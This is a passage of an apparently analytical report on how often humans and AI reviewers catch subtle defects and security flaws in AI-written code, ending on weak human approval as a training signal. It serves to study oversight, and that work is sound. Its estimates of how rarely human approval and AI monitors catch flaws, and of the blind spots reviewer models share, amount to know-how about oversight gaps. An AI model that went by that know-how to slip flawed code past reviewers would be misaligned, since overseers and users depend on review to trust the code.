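| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 |

The hardest defect to catch was a single extra character that changed "less than" to "less than or equal to". It merged a class from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven into one two-hour class. A participant who tested only classes that clearly overlapped or had a gap between them would have seen the right answer every time.

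### Where the checking went wrong

The billing task shows why a sensible test can miss a defect. The function should add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds as well. Suppose a participant tests it on a member with an approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25. The faulty code correctly returns $40. If the member instead has an approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40, the total should be zero, but the code still returns $40. So the participant can find the defect only by testing a refund or by noticing the mistake in the code.

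Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test runs and edits to work out how far they got in each task. The 43 unresolved defects break down like this:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Looked into a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
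| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 failures (67%), the participant did nothing beyond the required tests and general checks, such as rerunning the example from the task description or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. One said of the tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

Participants who looked into a specific risk did much better, resolving the defect in 26 of 40 tasks (65%). One noticed that the supplied example didn't mix capital and small letters, tried it, and saw the code fail. The most common difficulty was therefore thinking of what to test. However, the people who thought of a specific test may have been better programmers or had easier tasks, so telling everyone to test specific requirements might not raise their success rate to 65%. (Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted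 test, at least one of them by reading the code.)

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants had resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round, and they resolved 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They had already gone beyond the required tests about 92% of the time in the first round and did so no more often in the second, but their checks were better aimed and they more often understood the results. One participant who had failed a task suspected "a trap" and checked more thoroughly from then on. In ordinary work, people rarely find out so promptly which defects they missed, so the first-round rate may be a better guide than the overall rate of 39%.

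### Confidence, time and thoroughness

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had resolved the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, averaging 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. Seeing their first-round results didn't noticeably change this. The developers in earlier experiments with AI assistants were similarly overconfident.

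*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a similar problem with assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true of a program's result, for instance that a list is in order. Some researchers have suggested that people could review AI-written assertions instead of reading whole programs. In this experiment, 86 Python programmers each judged ten of them. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both.

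The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. If half of the assertions are correct, 59% of those that programmers accept will be correct (0.74 / (0.74 + 0.51) ≈ 0.59), only nine percentage points more than if they accepted assertions at random. Explanations in plain English didn't improve accuracy overall. Poor explanations made people more confident than they were with no explanation, and less accurate than they were with good ones.

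Time was more informative in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the code after finding the defect, so the figures don't show that another five minutes of checking would have been enough. More time on a task also didn't always mean more success. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on the class-merging task, where only one of 12 succeeded, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where nine did.

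Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. This rating was a better sign than confidence of whether they had caught a defect, at least when comparing one person's tasks. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect, and only one gave that task the lower rating. The rating was much less useful for comparing different people, because someone who generally gave high ratings didn't necessarily check more. Participants also gave the rating after finishing, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

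### After a failure and after a success

Before the main experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they checked less as the AI kept succeeding. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Another had started paying attention again when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The experiment offers some evidence for both effects. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. This fits older research on automation, which found that people monitor a system less closely once it seems reliable.

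But only six people had a correct task in between, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). Across all tasks, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one (40% against 39%). The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since 40% of the 35 later tasks is 14 defects but the breakdown by order gives 13, and with groups this small, even one more success would matter. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

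If the effect is real, people whose assistant writes working code nearly every time will rarely see the failures that would make them more careful, even though the code may still contain security flaws.

### Would security flaws be harder to catch?

For most subtle security flaws, 39% is probably too high. Each silent defect in this experiment broke a requirement that participants could reread at any time, and an ordinary example could expose it. By contrast, a request for a log-in page doesn't usually mention password hashing, and logging in normally won't reveal that the hash is weak. Testing the billing function only requires an understanding of refunds, but people who have never heard of certificate names won't think to test them.

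The set-up probably helped participants as well. The functions were short, and the researchers had warned everyone about the limits of the tests. Four of the six tasks began with faulty code, which gave participants more reason to be suspicious than most users have. They also worked in a laboratory wearing eye-tracking glasses, which may have made them more careful.

Other features of the study may have made the result too low. Nothing depended on the code, and one participant said they made less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. Only seven participants called themselves advanced programmers. People also recognise some security flaws on sight, as 65% of unprompted reviewers did with SQL injection. For a flaw that well known, an experienced developer might easily do better than 39%. A beginner or non-programmer would probably do worse.

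### A website with an open database

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans watch, became famous within days in January 2026. Its founder said, "I didn't write a single line of code", according to *Hacking Moltbook*, an account by Wiz, the cybersecurity firm that investigated the site. AI had written the code from his description. The site worked well enough to attract 1.5 million registered agents, run by only about 17,000 people.

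Moltbook used Supabase, a database service in which each website carries a key that visitors can see. This is safe as long as the owner also sets rules, called row-level security, about which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key could access almost everything in its database. An ordinary visitor wouldn't have noticed, because the pages don't show whether visitors can also get records they shouldn't.

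Researchers at Wiz found the problem within minutes of starting to look, and security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found it independently. The database exposed the agents' log-in credentials, private messages and about 35,000 email addresses. More than 6,000 of the addresses belonged to the agents' human owners, according to Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication for insurers. Most of the others belonged to people who had signed up for a planned product. Some private messages contained keys to other services, and users presumably thought the keys were safe there.

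The published accounts don't show what the founder, Matt Schlicht, checked before the site went live. He may have tested it carefully and still had no reason to question the database settings. Gal Nagli, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the firm had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*). Deng and colleagues also cite an official vulnerability record from 2025 that describes inadequate row-level security in the databases behind sites built with Lovable.

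Fixing Moltbook took four attempts, even with expert help. Wiz reported the exposure late on 31 January, and about 80 minutes later the first repair closed off some of the most sensitive records. A second repair protected the private messages. The researchers then found that outsiders could still change any post on the site, and after a third repair they found more exposed records, including 29,631 email addresses. The fourth repair came just under three hours after the first report.

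## How likely is a non-expert to catch a subtle flaw?

A non-expert is unlikely to catch a subtle security flaw. A professional developer who isn't thinking about security probably catches and fixes between 1% and 17% of them, and someone who can't program catches almost none. Asking the developer to look for security problems raises the range to about 28% to 53%. These are rough estimates based on several experiments, because nobody seems to have measured how often people with no security training catch a real flaw in AI-written code when they haven't been warned about it.

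### The nearest measurements

The closest experiment used students who had some security training. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Aware but Unprepared*, gave 61 undergraduates from a security class two short Python tasks and an AI assistant inside their code editor. All of them had programmed for at least two years, and 51 had already completed a security course. The researchers had secretly trained the assistant to suggest insecure code. Neither task mentioned security, and students could accept, change or ignore the assistant's suggestions.

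The first task was to encrypt and decrypt data, and the assistant suggested ECB, which reveals patterns. Of the 61 students, 58 handed in code that used it. Two of the other three had asked for a better mode by name, so they avoided the flaw without having to spot it. The third received the ECB suggestion and replaced it. The second task was to write a function that runs Linux commands. The assistant's version passed the whole command to a shell, a program that interprets text as instructions, so an attacker who controls part of the text may be able to add commands. Only the student who had replaced ECB removed this flaw.

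One success among 61 is 1.6%, but the true rate could be as high as about 9%. Distrust of AI didn't help much. Of the 31 students who said before the tasks that they distrusted the security of AI-written code, 28 still handed in the ECB version.

Park and colleagues conclude that students had the knowledge but didn't apply it. They may be right, but they didn't check whether the students knew ECB was weak, and completing a course doesn't guarantee that. The second task may also be a little harsh, because passing a command to a shell is dangerous only if an outsider can influence the command, and a student could reasonably have assumed that nobody would.

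There is some evidence on people who can't program, but it concerns data analysis. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes a study in which marketing and sales professionals judged AI-written analyses of marketing data. The researchers explained the code in plain language, repeatedly warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, and asked them to find the mistakes. Participants still often missed critical mistakes, including many that took no technical knowledge to recognise. They were working in their own field, so a security flaw would probably be harder for them to catch.

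The table sets the student experiment beside the nearest results from earlier sections.

| Source | Who was tested | What there was to catch | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 61 security students | ECB in AI-written code | 2% (5% avoided it) | – |
| Park and colleagues | The same students | Unsafe command in AI-written code | 2% | – |
| Bappy and colleagues | 14 engineers | Flaws in AI-written code | 14% | – |
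| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professional developers | Flaws in their own AI-assisted code | – | 7% called it insecure |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | 74 reviewers | Information leak in human-written code | 3% | 46% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | The same reviewers | MD5 in human-written code | 21% | 61% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | 66 reviewers | Negative number in human-written code | 21% | 32% |
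| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | 80 reviewers | SQL injection in human-written code | 65% | 81% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 Python users | Silent defects in AI-written code, not security flaws | 39% fixed | – |

The rates don't all measure the same thing. The 14% represents two engineers who had just discussed security in an interview, so they weren't entirely unprompted. The 7% is the share of developers who doubted their code, whether or not they knew what was wrong with it. But apart from SQL injection, no unprompted rate for a security flaw is above 21%.

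### Three chances multiplied together

The calculation behind the estimates is short:

Chance of a catch = chance of looking × chance of recognising the flaw once looking × chance of repairing it correctly

In the supervision experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants looked beyond the required tests in 65 of 71 tasks with a silent defect (92%). They recognised the defect, which here includes deciding that it mattered, in 30 of those 65 (46%), and repaired it in 26 of those 30 (87%). Participants therefore completed all three steps in 37% of the 71 tasks. Two further repairs that didn't follow these steps bring the total to 39%.

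Recognition was the weakest step. If everybody had looked, and nothing else had changed, the 37% would have risen only to 40%. If everybody who looked had recognised the defect, it would have risen to 79%.

For security flaws, the middle number, the chance that someone who reads the code notices the flaw, comes from the review experiments. Reviewers were given the code and asked to read it, so their detection rates exclude people who would never have opened the file. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, about 45% of professionals said they always check AI-written code. That is a reasonable low estimate of the chance that someone looks, and the 92% from the laboratory is a reasonable high one. The 87% for repairs may be too high, because it comes from short functions with written requirements. Moltbook's database, for example, took four attempts to fix.

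### A hundred security-relevant tasks

In Veracode's tests, AI-written code contained a flaw in 44% of tasks where a security mistake was possible. How many such flaws remain after a human review depends heavily on the kind of flaw and on whether anyone mentioned security.

| Review | Share of flaws caught | Flaws left out of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 44 |
| Unprompted, if all are like the information leak | 3% | 43 |
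| Unprompted, if all are like MD5 | 21% | 35 |
| Prompted, if all are like the information leak | 46% | 24 |
| Prompted, if all are like MD5 | 61% | 17 |

Even in the last row, about one task in six still has a flaw. The table's figures also hold only if the user reads every result and repairs every flaw they find. If only 87% of repairs work, the last row has 21 flaws instead of 17. If an unprompted user also reads the code only 45% of the time, the third row has 40 flaws instead of 35.

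The results combined in this example aren't fully comparable, because only one of the four kinds of flaw that Veracode tested, weak cryptography, matches either flaw in the 2022 review experiment. The example still helps compare the size of different improvements. The best model in Veracode's latest round left flaws in 32 of 100 tasks, so switching to it from an average model would remove 12 flaws. An unprompted reviewer who catches 21% of the average model's flaws would remove only nine.

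### Several flaws in one program

A program is only secure if the user catches every serious flaw in it. If a program has three flaws and the user has a 21% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all three is 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.21, or about 1%. About half of such users (51%) would catch at least one flaw, but nearly all of them would still put a flawed program online. When users are prompted, the chance of catching each flaw rises to 61%, and the chance of catching all three rises to 23%.

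Deng and colleagues audited live applications and found an average of about six flaws in each. A user who catches 61% of flaws would find all six about 5% of the time. For an even chance of finding all six, the user would need to catch 89% of flaws, which is higher than any rate in the table of measurements.

These figures assume that someone who catches one flaw is no more likely to catch another, which isn't quite true. Among the 117 prompted reviewers in the 2022 experiment, 54 found the information leak and 73 found the MD5 problem. 43 found both and 33 found neither, compared with about 34 and 24 if the two had been independent. Some people are better at this, or try harder, so the chance of catching all three flaws is somewhat above 1%, but it can't be above 21% even if the same people catch everything.

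### A range for each kind of user

These ranges are for flaws less familiar than SQL injection, and for users who don't ask an AI or run a security tool.

| User | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Can't program | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Student or novice programmer | 0–9% | 12–23% |
| Professional developer, not a security specialist | 1–17% | 28–53% |

I multiplied the three chances to get the professional's range. At the low end, the developer looks 45% of the time, recognises 3% of flaws and repairs 87% of those, which gives about 1%. At the high end, the developer looks 92% of the time and recognises 21% of flaws, which gives 17% with the same repair rate. The prompted range uses only the recognition rates (32% to 61%) and the repair rate, because a person who has agreed to do a security review will look. Some of the reviewers behind these rates had taken security courses, so developers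 with no training may do a little worse.

For SQL injection, the same method gives a professional about 25% to 52% unprompted and 70% prompted.

The novice's unprompted range is the uncertainty around the result of one student in 61. The prompted range is much less reliable. The supervision experiment had only six beginners. They fixed silent defects about 43% as often as intermediate programmers did, and the range depends on the assumption that beginners would trail professionals by the same proportion on security flaws.

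The ranges for people who can't program are guesses. Students who could read the code caught about 2% of flaws without a prompt, and people who can't read it would probably do no better. A prompt gives non-programmers a reason to look but doesn't help them understand the code. Kahn and Hastings cite work by Zi and colleagues in which even entry-level programming students understood AI-written code only 32% of the time. Non-programmers have a better chance mainly with flaws that show up when somebody types the right thing into the finished program, such as a negative number of holidays.

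### Effort in the laboratory and at work

People may try harder when the code is their own. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that higher stakes make reviewers more attentive, which would raise the ranges, particularly for professionals who are responsible for the code they release.

Real work also has deadlines, which can make people less careful. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." Real changes are often much longer than the roughly 140 lines reviewers saw in the holiday program, and longer changes are harder to review. The people in these experiments also knew researchers would look at their work. Mousavi and colleagues recorded developers' screens and told them security would count, yet only 7% called their AI-assisted code insecure.

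Higher stakes probably matter less for people who can't program. In a survey by Fawzy and colleagues, 65% of non-developers vibe coded for hobbies or creative projects and 28% for work, while 69% of professionals did so for work. Nearly a third of the non-developers had made web or mobile apps, and a hobby app may not feel important to its maker even if it stores other people's passwords. If non-developers did feel more responsible, they would check the code more often but wouldn't recognise many more flaws.

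Real stakes probably raise the upper end of the professional's range by a few points, while deadlines and long programs keep the lower end where it is.

### Familiar and unfamiliar flaws

The estimate depends more on which flaw the code contains than on anything else. Unprompted reviewers found SQL injection about 20 times as often as the information leak, so the average detection rate across all flaws depends on how common each one is.

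Assistants seem to be eliminating the familiar flaws first, which lowers the average detection rate. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* reports an experiment in which SQL injection accounted for about 7% of the flaws in programs written without AI, but only about 4% in programs written with Gemini. Most of the rest were cross-site request forgery, cross-site scripting and poor input validation. If users are good at spotting only the mistakes that assistants rarely make, they will catch a smaller share of flaws as assistants improve, even though their programs contain fewer flaws overall. The lower half of each range is therefore more realistic for code from a current assistant.

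### Does experience help?

Programming experience helps in some experiments and not in others. In the Gemini experiment, about five extra years of programming raised the odds of avoiding each flaw by 23% according to the paper's table of results, or by 43% according to its text. But experience explained only a small part of the difference between developers.

Security experience made no significant difference there. The 82 developers who reported some experience averaged 1.95 out of 5 for security, and the 56 who reported none averaged 2.20. Experience included anything from a degree to spare-time work on security, so the comparison may not have separated people who knew a lot from people who knew a little. The scores also rate the security of the finished code, not whether developers noticed flaws in it. One developer trusted Gemini's code because they were "not knowledgeable enough about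 security implementations" to tell whether it was insecure.

Bappy and colleagues also found that years of experience didn't reliably predict how well engineers handled security when using an AI assistant. Advanced programmers did much better than beginners in the supervision experiment, but the silent defects there were logic errors that general programming skill should help with.

A senior developer's chance of catching the flaw is probably in the upper half of the range for professionals, but seniority alone isn't a good reason to estimate higher than that range. Someone who has met the particular flaw before could do far better, as the bank employee who spotted the information leak did.

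### Asking an AI to check

A user who can't recognise a flaw can ask the assistant to look for one, which could raise every range in the table. After their experiment, Mousavi and colleagues tested this by adding a request for a security review to the end of 38 developers' conversations with Copilot. Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 programs that allowed outdated versions of TLS, and added the missing name check in 42% of cases. But it neither fixed nor mentioned the missing state parameter or PKCE in the Gmail programs.

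How much this helps depends on how often people ask. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, the typical respondent in all three groups agreed that they leave some of the checking to the AI. But few of them may be asking about security, since only two of the 44 developers in the Copilot experiment deliberately did. If 5% of users ask and the assistant then fixes 42% of the flaws, the overall catch rate rises by only about two percentage points. If everyone asks, it rises to at least 42% for a flaw like the missing name check, and people who can't program gain the most, because asking takes no programming skill.

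## Can tools and AI reviewers catch what the user misses?

AI reviewers can now catch many of the flaws that users miss. The best ones tested in autumn 2026 found about three quarters of the known flaws in a large set of real code changes. But someone has to run the reviewer, and its report helps only if the user or another AI acts on it correctly.

### Asking the assistant to check its own work

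The easiest check is to ask the assistant that wrote the code to review it. Mousavi and colleagues tried this after their experiment, using only the prompt "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices."

Copilot fixed nearly all the outdated TLS versions but only 42% of the missing name checks. For about a quarter of the programs without a name check (45% of those it didn't fix), it advised the user to check the name but left the code unchanged. For about a third, it provided neither a repair nor a warning.

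For the Gmail programs, Copilot did not report that the state parameter and PKCE were missing, but it did recommend protecting the program's secret key and access tokens. For the tokens, it suggested hidden files or stricter file permissions, which the researchers considered inadequate. A user who received this sensible-looking list of improvements could easily have thought the program was now secure.

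Asking a model to review its own code for security helps because it can often recognise a flaw that it has just written. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports an experiment with 89 pieces of AI-written code, each containing a flaw that the researchers had proved mathematically. When they asked each model for a security review of the code it had written, the models identified 70 of the 89 pieces (79%) as vulnerable. Every piece was flawed, so the experiment didn't measure how often the models wrongly flag secure code.

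The models in that experiment resemble the human reviewers who knew MD5 was weak but needed a reason to think about it. The user has to give them that reason, and hardly any developers in the main Copilot experiment did. A user who asked for PKCE by name might well have got it, but a user who already knows about PKCE needs a reviewer less.

### Scanners that look for known patterns

A static analyser checks code without running it, and a team can set one to run automatically on every change. GitHub's CodeQL, for example, turns a program into a graph of how its parts are connected and searches the graph for dangerous patterns. It applies the same checks to every file. To find SQL injection, it looks for a path from user input to a database query, and it can follow that path through several functions.

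An analyser finds only the flaws that somebody has written a rule for. GitHub has a rule for the missing name check in Java, but CryptoGuard, an analyser with a reputation for precision, missed the TLS mistakes when Mousavi and colleagues tried it. They knew of no automated tool for the OAuth mistakes, so two people read every program by hand.

Some flaws are hard to write a general rule for. For example, whether one employee may see another's salary depends on the company, and an analyser cannot determine from a multiplication that the number of holidays must be positive.

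Analysers raise false alarms for a related reason. They may be unable to tell that another part of the program has already cleaned the user's input, or that a suspicious path through the code can never run in practice. A stricter rule will catch more flaws but also flag more harmless code, and a user who can't read the code has no way to tell which warnings point to real flaws.

### From spelling corrections to security reviews

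AI reviewers don't need a rule for each flaw, but early ones were of little use for security. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested a preview version of the tool on seven collections of code with hundreds of documented flaws. It made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and minor style. In WebGoat, a training application full of classic security flaws, it reviewed 1,011 files and reported only one spelling mistake.

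The test was hard because the researchers submitted whole programs as single changes, and a reviewer normally sees far fewer files at once. When the researchers asked Copilot's chat to review an Android settings file that the review feature had skipped, it found vulnerabilities.

In November 2026, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri published a much more realistic test in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*. They used flaws that their employer, Airbnb, had confirmed and fixed in its own software. Outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb's engineers had reported the flaws.

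In one task, an AI agent reviewed the change that had introduced the flaw. In the other, it searched the code from just before the repair. The agent wasn't told what the flaw was, or whether there was one. GPT-5.5 then judged whether acting on the agent's findings would have substantially fixed the known flaw.

| Model | Flaws found when reviewing the change | Flaws found when searching the code |
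|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 of 40 | 30 of 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 40 | 35 of 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 | 18 of 49 |

Because the sample is small, GPT-5.5's score of 21 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate between 38% and 67%. It scored 23 after its instructions were rewritten based on a study of its misses, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

The agents' records show that they failed in some of the same ways as people. For 12 of the 40 changes, Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported no flaws. These changes were typically tiny, such as one altered parameter. In another case, Sonnet 4.6 noticed code that bypassed a permission check but described it as an unconventional approach. GPT-5.5 found that anyone could use the same code to trigger a privileged operation.

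Airbnb's instructions probably caused some of the misses. For reviews of changes, Airbnb told the agents that missing a theoretical problem was better than raising a false alarm. When the agents missed a flaw in a change, they usually reported no problems.

All three models consistently missed some kinds of flaw, including mistakes in business rules, libraries with known vulnerabilities, and pages that revealed data meant only for staff. In the last case, the code doesn't show which data is confidential, so a human reviewer from outside the company would probably miss the flaw too.

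### The latest models as reviewers

Newer models do better, at least on a different set of flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on changes that had introduced a vulnerability into widely used software such as Firefox and OpenSSL, using a collection of 265. The agent received each change, its description and the rest of the project's code. It got credit only if it explained what caused the flaw, so a vague warning about the right line didn't count.

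Grok 4.6 found 78% of the flaws, GPT-6 sol 76%, GLM 5.3 75% and Claude Opus 5.5 74%, with no significant differences among the four. The weakest of the eight models, MiniMax M3, found 32%. Progress has been fast. GPT-5.6 sol, whose documentation dates from July 2026, found 56%. Its successor, GPT-6 sol, found 58 flaws that the older model missed, and missed only four that the older model found. A review by Opus 5.5 took under 90 seconds on average and cost about 44 cents.

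The top four models did better than unprompted people did on any flaw in the review experiments, including SQL injection, and on much harder material than a page of code about holidays. The projects had accepted every one of these changes, so the models caught flaws that the projects' own checks had missed. Comparing the models with the developers on this benchmark is unfair to the developers, though, because it leaves out every flaw they caught before accepting a change.

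Most of the code is also unlike what a typical vibe coder produces. The projects are written in C, C++ and Rust, and nearly half the flaws involve memory, which languages such as Python and JavaScript mostly manage for the programmer. On average, the eight models found 73% of the memory flaws but only 52% of the logic errors, which are probably more like the mistakes in a web application.

### Showing the user the alternatives

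Another approach is to help the user look in the right place. A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns probabilities to many possible next tokens, but the user normally sees only the finished code. *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that also shows some of the alternatives.

HILDE highlights points where a different token would matter, such as the name of a hash function. The user can click a highlight to see other options, each with a short AI-written explanation, and swap one in. The model then rewrites the code that follows.

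Highlighting every point where the model was uncertain didn't work well, because models are often uncertain about trivial things like variable names. They can also be confident about a popular but insecure function. HILDE therefore uses a second model to estimate how much each alternative would change the program's behaviour.

Eighteen people, 16 of them students, did two tasks with HILDE and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model to write code. The researchers asked participants for code they would be comfortable publishing, but didn't tell them to focus on security. Participants left an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HILDE, 31% fewer than the 3.89 they left with the ordinary assistant. They also made 30 of their 42 deliberate security repairs with HILDE. They considered each suggestion for an average of 76 seconds with HILDE and 36 seconds with the ordinary assistant.

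HILDE gave people a reason to look and some of the knowledge they lacked. On the password task, the ordinary assistant suggested only a fast hash without a salt, and everybody who used it stored passwords insecurely. HILDE offered slower, safer methods and explained why they were better. (The researchers had tuned its instructions slightly towards security.)

HILDE didn't help with every flaw. On a task similar to the folder task in the Codex experiment, its users often blocked paths that used "..", but none dealt with symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. One person using the ordinary assistant fixed the whole problem after reading the documentation.

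HILDE's users still left more than two vulnerabilities each and were about as confident in their solutions as they were with the ordinary assistant. All of them could program, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations would help people who can't program.

### Does a person still need to look?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that most changes no longer need human inspection. AI agents can review every change at any hour, while human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements. Monperrus argues that requiring a person to approve AI-written code may even be harmful, because people approve code that looks right and passes its tests, and everyone then believes somebody has checked it. People would still review high-risk changes and step in when an agent was uncertain.

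The experiments on unprompted review largely support Monperrus's criticism of human approval. The plan for calling people in is the weak point, because nobody has a reason to step in when an agent misses a flaw and files an empty report, and someone who can't program may not know which changes are high-risk.

Livshits (2026) takes the opposite view of AI checkers in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*. A large program can run in too many ways for any checker to try them all, and serious flaws often lie in rare ones. When a checker finds nothing, Livshits writes, "not found" often just means "not reached". An attacker may also have more time or a stronger model, and next year's models may break code that withstands this year's.

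This is a good reason not to treat a clean report as proof of security, but it applies at least as much to human reviewers. Some systems try to prove that AI-written code is correct, but they ask the developer to confirm what the code should do or to settle doubtful cases, and Livshits expects vibe coders to accept whatever they are shown. Livshits proposes instead that models follow strict security rules while they write code, such as adding a bounds check whenever a program reads from an array. That would eliminate some flaws, but only those covered by a rule.

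For now, someone usually has to decide what to do with a reviewer's warnings, which can be difficult. Yang and colleagues also gave the models repaired versions of the 265 changes. Opus 5.5 reported an average of 2.6 problems per flawed version and 2.2 per repaired one, and at least one problem in 85% of the repaired versions. A user could hardly tell the two versions apart by counting warnings. Some of the problems reported in the repaired versions may have been real flaws elsewhere in the code, since the researchers checked only whether the original flaw was gone.

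Models can also flag a file involved in the flaw but report a different problem, as they did in 68% of the misses. One flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, made the program use memory after releasing it. All eight models commented on the right file, but four reported a leak (memory that is never released) and the three GPT models reported a logic error. An expert investigating these warnings might have found the real flaw, but a user who accepted a fix for the wrong problem could have left the real one in place.

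Anthropic's specialised review software increased the share of flaws that Opus 5.5 found from 74% to 82% on the changes it completed. It also more than tripled the number of reported problems the user had to deal with, from an average of 2.5 per change to 8.4.

### Letting the AI make the repairs

A user who can't judge the warnings can ask the AI to fix everything. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) tested an automatic version of this. Four Claude models wrote Python programs for 26 requests, a second AI reviewed them, and the original model revised its code. Warnings from two static analysers fell by 42% on average. When the model also received the analysers' warnings, they fell by 57%. That figure overstates the improvement because the same analysers measured the result.

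Depending on the model and method, 15% to 22% of the revisions introduced a kind of warning that the original code didn't have. This suggests that automatic repair can create new problems, although not every warning is a real flaw.

A rough calculation shows what automatic review might achieve. Suppose 100 security-relevant tasks produce 44 flaws, as in Veracode's tests, and an automatic reviewer finds three quarters of them, or 33, leaving 11. If 18% of the 33 repairs introduce a new flaw, that adds about six, for a total of 17. A prompted developer who caught 61% of the flaws and repaired those perfectly would also leave 17, but automatic review doesn't require the user to know anything about security. These rates come from different kinds of code, so the true number could be quite different.

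### Do the author and the reviewer miss the same flaws?

A second reviewer adds less if it tends to miss the same flaws as the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this is likely when models from the same family write and review the code, because they share much of their training. If two reviewers each miss 25% of flaws, about 6% will get past both if their misses are independent, but the full 25% will if they always miss the same ones.

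In Yang and colleagues' results, AI reviewers often missed the same flaws, even when different companies made the models. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 all missed the same 27 of the 265 flaws. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have missed only three or four. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws, compared with an expected number of less than one if their mistakes had been independent.

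Similar training could explain this, but some flaws may be hard for any reviewer to find. The AI judge may also have rejected correct answers or applied overly strict criteria. People can miss the same flaws as each other too. In the 2022 experiment, some reviewers found neither planted flaw.

Whether a model is especially likely to miss its own mistakes is a separate question. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of which were code. Two reviews by Opus together found 43% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 57%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't show how well Opus spots its own mistakes.

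*Broken by Default* tested models on their own mistakes, and they recognised 79% of them, so models can spot most of the flaws they write. They might be unable to spot the rest, or they might have found some of them on a second attempt.

Having a different model review the code can make it better or worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) measured whether programs worked, not whether they were secure. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed code by OpenAI's Codex, it fixed 26 failing programs and broke five working ones. When Codex reviewed Claude's code, it fixed three and broke 13. Users would therefore do better to choose a strong reviewer than one that is merely different from the model that wrote the code.

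Stronger models may also share more blind spots. Song cites Kim and colleagues' analysis of more than 350 models, based mostly on multiple-choice questions, in which larger and more accurate models made more similar mistakes. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

An AI reviewer may miss the same flaws as the AI that wrote the code. The clearest example is the Gmail task, in which Copilot overlooked the state parameter and PKCE both when writing code and when reviewing it. Mousavi and colleagues suspect this happens because these mistakes are common in the public code that models learn from.

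## What does this mean for supervising AI by human approval?

Human approval is weak evidence that AI-written code is secure, so training a model only on approval would do little to improve its code's security. Suppose half of all working programs contain one subtle flaw. On the earlier estimate, professional developers who aren't thinking about security catch and fix between 1% and 17% of such flaws, so between 41.5% and 49.5% of the programs they approve would still be flawed. But AI companies now mostly use other signals, such as tests, to train models to write code, so the code's security depends a lot on how well those signals measure it.

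### From a rating to a reward

AI companies use human judgement in training through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or score a model's answers. The company then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a person would give, because asking a person about every answer would take too long. It then adjusts the original model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. If the raters overlook something, the predicted scores probably won't reflect it either.

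Supervising AI by human approval relies on it being easier to judge an answer than to write one. That is usually true of a summary or a joke, but less so of a certificate check, because noticing that the check is missing takes much the same knowledge as writing it.

People also judge a model's work after its release. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, the company compares versions of the model by how users respond to them, and the person who asked for a program decides whether to run it.

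### Two registration pages

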